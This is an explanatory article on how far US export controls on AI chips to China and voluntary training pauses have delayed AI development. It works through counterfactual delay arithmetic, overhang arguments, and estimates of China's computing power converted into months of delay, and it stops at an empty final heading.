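# How much export controls and restraint have slowed AI, and who deserves credit

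## What it means to slow AI, and which measures have tried

Export controls are legal limits on selling or supplying goods and services to foreign parties. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States directs them mainly at China. They cover the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, the machines that make those chips and, since November 2026, chips bound for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Some AI companies have also restrained themselves by pausing training or withholding a finished model from the public. Any estimate of the time gained depends on which development is said to have been delayed and on when it would have happened without these measures, which nobody observed.

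### Delay, acceleration and lag

The delay that a measure causes is the date on which a capability arrives minus the date on which it would have arrived without the measure:

D = T(actual) − T(counterfactual)

The counterfactual is what would have happened if nobody had taken the measure. Suppose a Chinese developer's model first passes a demanding programming test in September, but would have passed in May without export controls. The delay is the actual date minus the counterfactual date, which is four months. Now suppose the developer gets an unexpected shipment of chips and passes in May, but would have passed in September without it. The delay is then minus four months, usually called an acceleration. Delays and accelerations can be estimated in the same way, with the same uncertainty about the counterfactual date.

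A delay is easy to confuse with a lag because both are measured in months. The lag is how long a follower, a developer behind the frontier, takes to match a capability after it first appears at the frontier (the most capable AI that anyone has at a given date). If an American company had passed the programming test in January, the Chinese developer's lag would be eight months, but the controls would account for only four of them, because the developer would have trailed by four months anyway. A long lag therefore doesn't prove that there was any delay, and the delay can be large even when the lag is short if the follower would otherwise have drawn level or gone ahead.

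### Three meanings of "slowing AI"

People who say that a measure slowed AI may mean that it delayed the frontier, so that a capability first appeared anywhere in the world later than it otherwise would have. This sense matters to those who want more time for safety research or legislation before the most capable systems exist. They may instead mean that a follower reached the capability later while the frontier advanced as before, which changes who leads and by how much. Or they may mean that the public got slower access to existing models because a company held a model back or lacked the chips to serve all its users.

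The same policy can slow AI by one of these measures and not by another. The AI Frontiers commentary *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) concluded that controls had badly hindered Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. The controls might, however, have made those models harder to offer at scale. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access for outside programmers, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. If so, the shortage slowed public access to R1 without delaying the model itself.

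Policy can also slow the follower while speeding up the frontier. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by an analyst at CSIS, a Washington research institute, treats export controls as half of a strategy in which the controls restrict China's supply of computing power while American industrial policy and foreign partnerships expand the US supply. A widening gap would then reflect both Chinese delay and American acceleration, and its size alone would not show how much each contributed. This hardly matters to someone who cares about the American lead, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants the most capable AI to arrive later, because expanding the US supply works against that goal.

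### The controls on China since 2018

The current series of measures began in 2018, when US officials started pressing the Netherlands to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which the state partly owns. These tools use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuit patterns on a chip. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes them, and each costs more than $100 million. The Dutch government blocked the sale of a tool that SMIC would have received in 2019. AI Frontiers describes the purpose as keeping China technologically behind the United States, though this is a commentator's reading, not an official aim.

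If the blocked sale had gone through, according to AI Frontiers, SMIC would have followed its first EUV tool with many more, Beijing would have added public investment, and SMIC would have become the largest producer of advanced AI chips after Taiwan's TSMC. Western chipmakers, expecting lower profits, would have invested less. SMIC would almost certainly have received the first tool, since it had already arranged the purchase. The later steps are judgements, each less secure than the one before. If Western firms did invest more because SMIC stayed small, blocking the sale may have sped up progress at the frontier while holding back a follower.

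On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions to the chips themselves. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Department of Commerce, described the new rules as limiting China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". According to AI Frontiers, the rules had a wider purpose. By its account, US officials had been following research on scaling laws, the observed pattern that larger training runs yield more capable models, and had shifted from containing Chinese technology in general to constraining China's AI industry in particular. Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar limits on those tools.

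BIS tightened the rules on 17 October 2023 with two texts. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dealt with advanced chips and supercomputers, and the other text dealt with manufacturing equipment. Since the 2022 controls, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, had sold China modified versions of its products, the A800 and H800, and the new rules stopped those sales too. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced a threshold based on how fast chips exchange data with one based on performance density, and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to catch shipments by indirect routes. The official aim was to keep the 2022 controls effective and durable and to "close loopholes", and the underlying concern was still Chinese military modernisation.

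Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips rented time on them in South-East Asia instead. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, it did not expressly address whether renting out the chips' computing power to such an entity counted. BIS now maintains that the rule covered renting all along. For estimating delay, the practice matters more than the legal argument, because while Chinese developers could rent, the controls took away less computing power than the list of banned chips would suggest.

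The next round, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, appeared in the Federal Register on 5 December 2024. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need beside them, and refined the criteria for advanced chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the rule's primary goal, in the firm's own words, as restricting China's access to cutting-edge capabilities. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that limited the export of certain model weights (the trained numerical values that make up a model). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

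Policy then went back and forth over two Nvidia chips. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to sell it to China, because the government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government said it would grant licences. The H200 is considerably stronger, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026. For the H200 and similar or weaker chips, BIS would now review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and they may not delay any American order.

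BIS said that relaxation was meant to maintain American technological superiority and secure the benefits of leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports. Within little more than three years, the bureau had thus cited the national interest in staying ahead to justify both withholding chips and selling them. The President's position had shifted again by 20 November 2026. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and could accept none going at all, though he said that if America did not sell them, "they'll make them themselves". He was claiming, in effect, that Chinese production would replace the missing imports and shrink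 any delay.

The most recent measure covers remote access, in which companies rent computing power in a data centre abroad instead of importing the chips. BIS (2026) announced the rule in a release dated 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre worldwide that supplies companies headquartered in China with computing power above a set threshold. BIS said the rule aims to prevent such arrangements in third countries from circumventing existing restrictions. The text of the rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), adds the purpose of keeping "certain foreign actors" from using American computing technology against US national security and foreign policy interests.

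The official aims of this series of controls are military advantage, technological superiority and closing gaps in earlier rules. None includes a target for how many months Chinese AI should fall behind. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the whole series as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models, both military and civilian. CSIS describes it as an attempt to "push China back as far as possible" and criticizes the policy for lacking well-defined measures of success. Delay is therefore a measure that outside analysts have applied to the controls. A rule that kept chips out of weapons laboratories would have met the October 2022 aim even if it had delayed no commercial models.

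### Pauses, withheld releases and restrictions

A training pause is a developer's decision to stop some or all training for a time. Training produces new capabilities, so a pause at a leading company can delay advances at the frontier. The delay may be shorter than the pause, because staff can continue other research, the company may use its computers more heavily afterwards, and a close rival may reach the same capabilities first.

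In a withheld release, a company keeps a finished or nearly finished model from the public or gives it only to selected users. This delays public access but not the capability itself, and the company can keep using the model internally, including for research on the next one. Withholding may also slow companies that are behind, because one way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, and outsiders cannot collect outputs from a model they cannot use.

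When a government restricts AI development, the company that bears the burden does not make the decision. Export controls limit a developer's inputs, above all chips, so they can affect both how soon it trains a model and how many people it can then serve. They also leave the developer free to look for ways around them and give it a motive to do so. A company that pauses by choice has no such motive, although its competitors may take advantage of the pause.

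These categories can overlap, as they did with Nvidia's H200 chip. Financial Express reports that by November 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, Beijing was restricting imports to promote domestic processors, and around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. A Chinese laboratory without H200s that month may have lacked them because of an American rule, a Chinese rule or the supplier's own decision. If any one of these would have been enough, removing only one would not have changed the outcome, so the delay formula gives zero for each measure taken individually.

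### Four ways to estimate a delay

Nobody can observe when an AI capability would have arrived without a given measure, so researchers study the measure's effect in four ways. They can take a forecasting model that derives arrival dates from inputs such as effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), change the inputs to what they would have been without the measure, and see how far the date moves. They can also measure how long followers take to match a capability at the frontier, and check whether that lag grew after a control took effect. Other studies compare firms affected by a control with similar unaffected firms, before and after it took effect, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Finally, researchers can ask the people who build or finance the models how the measure affected them.

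Testimony of this last kind is the quickest to gather but the hardest to convert into an estimate of delay. Shortly after the rule on remote access took effect, Zhang Yi, founder of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, described a "very evident" impact of chip restrictions on model development, in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. He expected acute short-term pressure on the training of language models but did not estimate the delay in months. He also expected the restrictions to speed up the adoption of Chinese chips, which could shrink an early delay later on.

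## The arithmetic of delay and of acceleration

Subtracting one arrival date from another gives the delay to a single developer. The delay to the frontier takes one more step, because a capability reaches the frontier as soon as any developer has it. If T(A), T(B) and T(C) are the dates on which three developers reach the capability, the frontier date F is the earliest of them:

F = min(T(A), T(B), T(C))

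### A race between three developers

In this invented example, developer A would reach the capability in month 24, B in month 30 and C in month 33, so the frontier date is month 24 and A leads by six months. We assume for now that nothing one developer does changes another's date. The table shows the results of four changes of twelve months each.

| Change | A | B | C | Frontier date | Effect on the frontier |
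|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 30 | 33 | 24 | |
| A pauses for 12 months | 36 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 6 months later |
| A speeds up by 12 months | 12 | 30 | 33 | 12 | 12 months earlier |
| B slips by 12 months | 24 | 42 | 33 | 24 | none |
| B speeds up by 12 months | 24 | 18 | 33 | 18 | 6 months earlier |

If A pauses for a year, B gets there in month 30, so the frontier slips by only six months, however long A stays stopped. If A speeds up, the frontier moves forward by the full amount. A setback to B doesn't change the frontier date, but it makes C the nearest rival and widens A's lead from six months to nine. If B speeds up by a year, the first six months of its gain only bring it level with A, and the other six move the frontier forward.

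If the leader is L months ahead, a pause of p months delays the frontier by p or L months, whichever is smaller, while an acceleration of p months advances it by p. If a follower is g months behind, a pause doesn't move the frontier, and an acceleration of p months advances it by p − g, as long as p is larger than g. For a leader six months ahead, a year's pause therefore delays the frontier by six months, while a year's acceleration advances it by twelve. The effects of pausing and accelerating differ only when the change is larger than the leader's lead or the follower's gap. If the same leader pauses or speeds up by three months, the frontier moves by three months. Whether praise and blame should also be unequal is a moral question that the arithmetic doesn't settle.

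How much a pause achieves also depends on who else joins it. If A and B both stop for a year, C gets there first, in month 33, and the frontier is delayed by nine months. A's pause alone would have delayed it by six months, and B's alone not at all. All three have to stop to delay it by the full year. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the debate over pausing AI, describes the resulting objection that if America pauses and China doesn't, China catches up, and that the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to comply. In the illustration, A delays the frontier by six months by pausing alone, but goes from six months ahead of B to six months behind it.

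B's setback has no effect on the frontier date only if A arrives on schedule. Suppose A has an even chance of a technical failure that delays it to month 36. If B is on time, the frontier date is month 24 or month 30, which averages 27. If B is a year late, the fallback is C in month 33, and the average becomes 28.5. Slowing B delays the frontier by a month and a half on average, because B might have been first. The expected effect of chip controls on the global frontier therefore depends on how likely a Chinese laboratory was to get there first.

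### When developers copy and react

Real developers learn from one another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and that one party's use of them doesn't leave less for others. Chips are physical objects, and a seller can refuse to supply them. If B and C build on what A publishes or sells, a pause at A leaves them less to build on.

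Suppose B and C each slip by half the length of A's pause. After a twelve-month pause, A and B both arrive in month 36 and C in month 39, so the frontier is delayed by the full twelve months and A's lead no longer caps the delay. If B and C slip by only a quarter of the pause, B arrives in month 33 and the frontier is delayed by nine months. In general, the delay is the smaller of p and L + kp, where p is the length of the pause, L is A's lead over B, and k is the share of the pause that passes through to the followers. When k is one half, a pause of up to a year delays the frontier by its full length. With a longer pause, B again arrives before A, so an eighteen-month pause delays the frontier by fifteen months.

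Copying doesn't change what happens when A accelerates, because A's own date already sets the frontier. It therefore narrows the gap between the effects of a leader's pause and a leader's acceleration, and closes it in the example where k is one half. Copying also weakens controls on a follower's chips, because a laboratory short of chips can still import ideas and so loses less time than if it had to discover everything itself.

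The value of k is hard to observe. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that capabilities spread too fast for anyone to keep a lead. Fast copying would narrow the gap this way, but so would independent progress in China. A halt by an American company would delay Chinese systems only if they depend on copying.

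Developers also respond to each other's position. If B's setback extends A's lead to nine months and A uses two of them for extra testing, the frontier arrives two months later, entirely because of A's choice. A may instead hurry because it fears that B's government will respond with a crash programme. Abiri describes a similar fear among policymakers, many of whom have since 2022 treated safety rules as a handicap in a race. He also doubts that scrapping the rules speeds up innovation. If he is right, the fear can change policy a lot without changing arrival dates much.

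A pause can also lead rivals to speed up. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause in some countries would give governments elsewhere a reason to promote their own AI research and try to leap ahead. If B responds to A's twelve-month pause by gaining three months, it arrives in month 27 and half the delay is gone. If it gains eight, it arrives in month 22 and the pause has brought the frontier forward by two months. Yet Belrose also assumes that AI in the countries that don't pause would improve at a "somewhat reduced pace", as one would expect if they had less to copy. Nobody has measured whether this slowdown would be larger than the speedup from rivalry.

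A dispute about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, illustrates how far such judgements can move an estimate. In the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano and a critic disagreed about how much later artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The essay discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training models on people's ratings that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The critic estimated that the release added about $10 billion of investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, some two to five percent, but estimated that holding ChatGPT back would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen.

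They differed over what other people would have done. Christiano thought that the public was underestimating language models and would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, so the release mostly brought investment forward. The critic thought that the new money went more directly into AGI research than most AI investment does, and thought it possible that ChatGPT had transformed the race between Google and Microsoft. In terms of the illustration, Christiano believed that another trigger was close behind, while the critic believed that the release had sped up everyone at once. Both figures are informed guesses, and their midpoints differ by a factor of nearly five, even though they agreed about the money.

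### Catching up after a pause

So far the calculation has followed a single capability. Someone who wants more time before a much more advanced system exists also needs to know how much of the delay will remain when that system arrives. Chips keep improving during a pause and researchers keep having ideas, so developers may be able to advance several steps quickly when training resumes. Writers on AI call this unused potential an overhang.

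In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. Once a pause ends, developers may return immediately to the underlying curve of progress, or they may resume at their old rate from where they stopped. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but says he doesn't know where. Suppose that A, B and C all stop for a year just before month 24, so that the capability arrives in month 36, and that without the pause A would have reached a more advanced capability in month 48. With no catch-up, the advanced capability arrives in month 60. With full catch-up, it still arrives in month 48. With half, it arrives in month 54, six months late instead of twelve.

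Stein-Perlman notes that the same unknown determines whether a company that pauses alone gives up its lead. If A can catch up completely, it regains its place ahead of B, but its pause doesn't delay later capabilities. If it can't, the pause has a more lasting effect, but A loses more of its lead. The effect of acceleration shrinks in much the same way. Where the supply of chips sets the underlying curve, a company that gets a year ahead of the curve will then progress more slowly and lose part of that year by a later milestone.

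The case for a large overhang starts with hardware. Belrose observes that most proposals for a pause leave chip research alone, partly because graphics processors have so many other uses. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and all of it would be available for training the day the pause ended. Lifting the pause in stages would soften the jump, but Belrose expects politics to be too messy for a careful schedule. A reader of the AI Impacts blog suggests that AI would catch up more after a pause than other fields would, because its bottleneck may be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains a frontier model. In other fields, the bottleneck is usually research on the technology itself.

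Some versions of the argument use much bigger numbers. A commenter on the essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculates that over three years, new chips would multiply the computing power a given budget buys by 64, better algorithms would contribute at least another factor of 64, and growing budgets would add a factor of eight, for a total increase of about 32,000-fold. The estimate for chips comes from comparing two generations of consumer graphics cards and assuming three more improvements of the same size. At Belrose's rate, it would be about 2.3 instead of 64. The commenter also assumes that algorithms keep improving and budgets keep growing, which is reasonable if the pause covers only the largest training runs, but much less so if it covers AI research generally.

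Even a very large overhang can at most cancel the delay caused by a pause. For a capability to arrive earlier than it would have without the pause, there has to be some further cause, such as new companies that used the pause to catch up and then raced the old leaders, a possibility that another commenter on the essay raises. Belrose worries mainly about the suddenness of the jump, which would leave little time to correct mistakes between one generation of models and the next. That is a reason to dislike a pause even if it does delay progress.

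The historical record is evidence against all this. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend that an outside event had interrupted and that then recovered quickly because the technology's main input had kept improving. He found one partial case, the land speed record. It stalled in 1939, when war production took over industry, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast gains followed, but they fell short of the old trend and then stopped. Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but a technical difficulty caused the interruption, not an outside event. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, the American navy between the world wars came up as a possible second case, though a navy's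 size depends more on international tension than on technology.

Heninger's several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because only the technologies that an outside event interrupted test the idea, and he doesn't say how many of those there are. His explanations may be more useful than the tally. Temporary bans tend to last or to leave rules behind, as happened when American biologists replaced the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines. Investors and students who see a field banned go elsewhere, and the students are slower to return. Chipmakers that lose one of their largest groups of customers have less reason to improve their chips.

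*Against "argument from overhang risk"* extends that last point to every input, from chip factories to the engineers who keep large training runs going. It adds that many steps have to happen in order, so some lost time can't be made up at any price. Stein-Perlman's example is that a very large training run goes better if the same team did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. He also says a pause interrupts feedback loops in which better models bring in revenue, attract staff and help with research.

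How much of a delay lasts therefore depends on the length and breadth of the pause. A pause of a few weeks at one company will hardly change chip orders or career choices, and the company may make up most of the lost time. A five-year ban across the industry would change both, and less of the lost progress would be recovered when it ended. Stein-Perlman thinks overhang clearly doesn't apply to measures that make computing power more expensive, and export controls on chips have roughly that effect on the buyers they target. Chips that a Chinese laboratory never received do not accumulate in its data centre for later use. An overhang would require a sudden reversal of the controls, or a stock of chips ready to ship, like the H200s that Financial Express reported waiting in Hong Kong.

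### When the delay grows

A lasting cut in the growth of computing power can produce a delay that gets longer with every milestone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive this from the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. Let H be the time horizon, C the computing power used for training, and Q the efficiency of the algorithms. The time horizon depends on the product of the last two, which is effective compute:

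H = f(QC)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, E. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of research:

dQ/dt ∝ Q^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how strongly progress responds to experiments. In the long run, Q then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Between 2019 and 2025 computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, which implies that a one percent rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experiments take constant shares of all computing power, and that total grows at rate g, the growth rate of the horizon is

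g(H) = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. METR found that the horizon doubled every seven months, so after such a cut it would double every fourteen. This would delay a milestone two doublings away by 14 months and one four doublings away by 28 months.

To test the constant γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same and only the computing power differs. A single slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, and the researchers do not treat the result as decisive. They then apply the formula to OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long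 tasks half the time would arrive four years late, in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years late. The dates depend on a trend that ends in 2025, but the pattern of widening delays follows from the formula whatever the dates.

### What the four methods have to assume

An analyst who uses this kind of forecasting model to estimate a delay has to assume that the relationship also holds when developers lose computing power, and that the shortage doesn't lead them to economise in ways they would otherwise have ignored. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve only through a developer's own experiments, which describes a follower poorly because a follower can also copy. If half of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms, and a Chinese laboratory can copy all of them, halving its growth in computing power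 slows the growth of its time horizon by a quarter rather than by half. The result is also a date for only one developer, and estimating a delay at the frontier requires dates for all the others.

If a follower falls further behind after a control takes effect, the change in its lag equals its delay only if the leader kept to its old schedule and the lag would otherwise have stayed the same. If the leader itself pauses, the change in lag no longer measures the delay. In the example where A pauses for twelve months and B and C slip by six, everyone arrives later, but B's lag shrinks from six months to zero. Unlike an early arrival, a late one may also not have happened yet, and until it does, the lag so far is only a minimum.

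Difference-in-differences assumes that the affected firms would otherwise have developed in parallel with the unaffected ones. A study of delay must also assume that the comparison firms did not benefit from the restriction. If a seller barred from China offers its chips to American companies instead, those companies speed up and the comparison exaggerates the Chinese delay. A study can also understate the delay, because firms that see a control coming can stockpile, which postpones the effect, and firms that the control drives out of business may vanish from the data. Both problems are smaller in a study of acceleration from an unexpected windfall, which gives firms no reason to stockpile beforehand and closes few of them.

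People who sped up can describe what they did with the extra chips or money, but people who were delayed have to describe a training run that never took place. The listener has to assume that the run would have gone roughly as planned and that the shortage was the only obstacle. Executives also have reason to stress the shortage when they hope for subsidies or looser controls, and to play it down when they talk to investors.

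## Counting the chips China did not get

Chip counts can provide the inputs for a forecasting model. An analyst adds up the computing power Chinese developers have, estimates what they would have had without export controls, and converts the difference into months of delay. Nobody outside China knows the current total precisely, and the total without controls is partly a guess about what Chinese companies would have bought.

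### China's computing power by source

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and a chip that performs half as many 8-bit calculations per second counts as half an H100. The conversion ignores memory, so it suits training better than inference (running a finished model for users), where memory matters a great deal. An H20, for example, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it may be the better chip for inference.

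In April 2026 the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up every source of China's chip supply he could find. His ChinaTalk article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or some 14 percent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had produced worldwide.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
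| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, but these have the combined computing power of only 224,000 H100s. The 116,000 H800s that Nvidia sold in the year before the United States restricted them add about half that much. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total.

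Smuggling is much harder to count. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, extrapolated from known cases and reached a median estimate of around 140,000 chips in 2024, a figure Zakaria built on. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, gives a higher median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It started from public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents and discounted them for errors and for chips that may never have reached China. It then assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the trade, which gave 530,000. A separate calculation from the number of sellers in China and their typical volumes gave 700,000.

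Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, for which Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. A single new case can also change the estimate substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

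Remote access is the largest entry in the table and the one Zakaria trusts least. He included a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements, and he doubted that Chinese laboratories could use distant data centres for large training runs. By November his publication, ChinaTalk, had changed its view. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowers the rented share to about a fifth of China's total computing power but puts it at a third of the power suitable for training frontier models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Part of the evidence comes from Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that the developers of six leading Chinese models had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could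 add more than 60 percent to China's computing power.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimates a larger total. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report, puts IFP's estimate at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including a million accessed remotely, and its projection for 2027 at 8.8 million. Hindustan Times reports that IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's total to remote access and a fifth to smuggling. These counts are fairly close on how much computing power China rents. In all of them, a large part of China's computing power came through routes that the controls were meant to close or had not yet covered.

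ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* seems to confirm the April total. In it, Nick Corvino calculated that training and serving China's models required at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that Chinese companies use 20 percent of their whole fleet at any time, he also arrived at 2.8 million. A rate of 30 percent would give 1.9 million, so the close match is partly luck. An official Chinese figure, which a ChinaTalk reader found in a government speech, puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official meant 16-bit calculations, which is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but half as much if he meant 8-bit.

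### What China would have had

The simplest way to estimate how many chips China would have bought without controls is to assume that its companies would have kept buying as before. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis written after the H200 decision of December 2025, McGuire notes that Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. The same share of the 20 million H100-equivalents produced worldwide would be four to five million.

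Dividing that by the 2.8 million in Zakaria's count gives a shortfall factor of 1.4 to 1.8. This understates the shortfall, because it compares chips that companies would have owned with a total that includes rented ones. If we count only the 1.8 million chips inside China, the factor is 2.2 to 2.8. If the controls had also stopped all smuggling, China would have had about 1.4 million chips, and the factor would be roughly 3 to 3.5.

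Chinese companies might not have kept their old share of a market that has grown so fast. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he attributes the gap mainly to China's lack of chips. But Chinese companies may also have been short of money. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia imports would also have lowered the total, unless McGuire is right that they were a bargaining tactic provoked by the American controls.

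Manufacturers also could not simply have made the missing chips on top of everything else. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) points out that Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, compete with its Blackwell chips for memory, processor dies and packaging. When supply is tight, some of the computing power that controls take from China goes to American companies. The world may therefore have lost far fewer than the two million H100-equivalents missing in China.

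The American lead over China in computing power does not measure the effect of the export controls, since the United States would have led without them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study with Epoch AI, found 75 percent of total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, a ratio of five to one. Its dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and records machines by location, not by user. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about 16 to one.

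### From a shortfall to months

Let r be the computing power that a developer would have had divided by what it has, and let G be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The developer reaches any given level later by the time it takes to grow by a factor of r. If D is that delay in years, then G^D = r, which gives

D = ln r / ln G

Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power used to train notable models has grown fourfold to fivefold a year. If it grows fivefold a year from hardware alone, a developer with a fourfold shortfall is delayed by ln 4 / ln 5, or 0.86 years (about ten months). If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the delay falls to about six months, because the developer needs less time to make up the shortfall.

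| Shortfall r | Delay at G = 5 | Delay at G = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 2.8 | 7.7 months | 4.6 months |
| 4 | 10.3 months | 6.1 months |
| 16 | 20.7 months | 12.3 months |

The rough shortfall of 1.4 to 2.8 corresponds to a delay of six weeks to eight months. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the shortfall, counting errors affect it less than one might fear. If an analyst has missed half of the shortfall, the true delay is three or five months longer, whatever the original estimate.

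The formula seems to exaggerate the delay, judging by the size of the American lead. If China had followed the same path with a sixteenth of the computing power, its models should trail by a year or more, but 80,000 Hours reports a lag of six and a half months. Effective compute would have to grow about 167-fold a year for a sixteenfold gap to produce such a short lag, and nobody claims it grows that fast. Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways. ServerNews reports that IFP gives distillation as one of the main reasons, and the companies may also devote a larger share of their chips to training. These factors probably also offset part of the shortfall from export controls.

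The same cut can also produce quite different delays depending on G. Suppose Chinese developers lost all their rented computing power, a third of what ChinaTalk considers usable for frontier training. To make up the loss, they would have needed 1.5 times what they had left, which the formula converts to a delay of three months at G = 5 and less than two at G = 15. ChinaTalk's headline figure is six months, but it refers to a lead in computing power. The formula would give six months if computing power grew by a factor of about 2.25 a year. That is much slower than the largest training runs have grown, but close to the growth of China's total stock, which IFP expected to increase by a factor of 1.9 between 2026 and 2027.

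### When the shortfall widens

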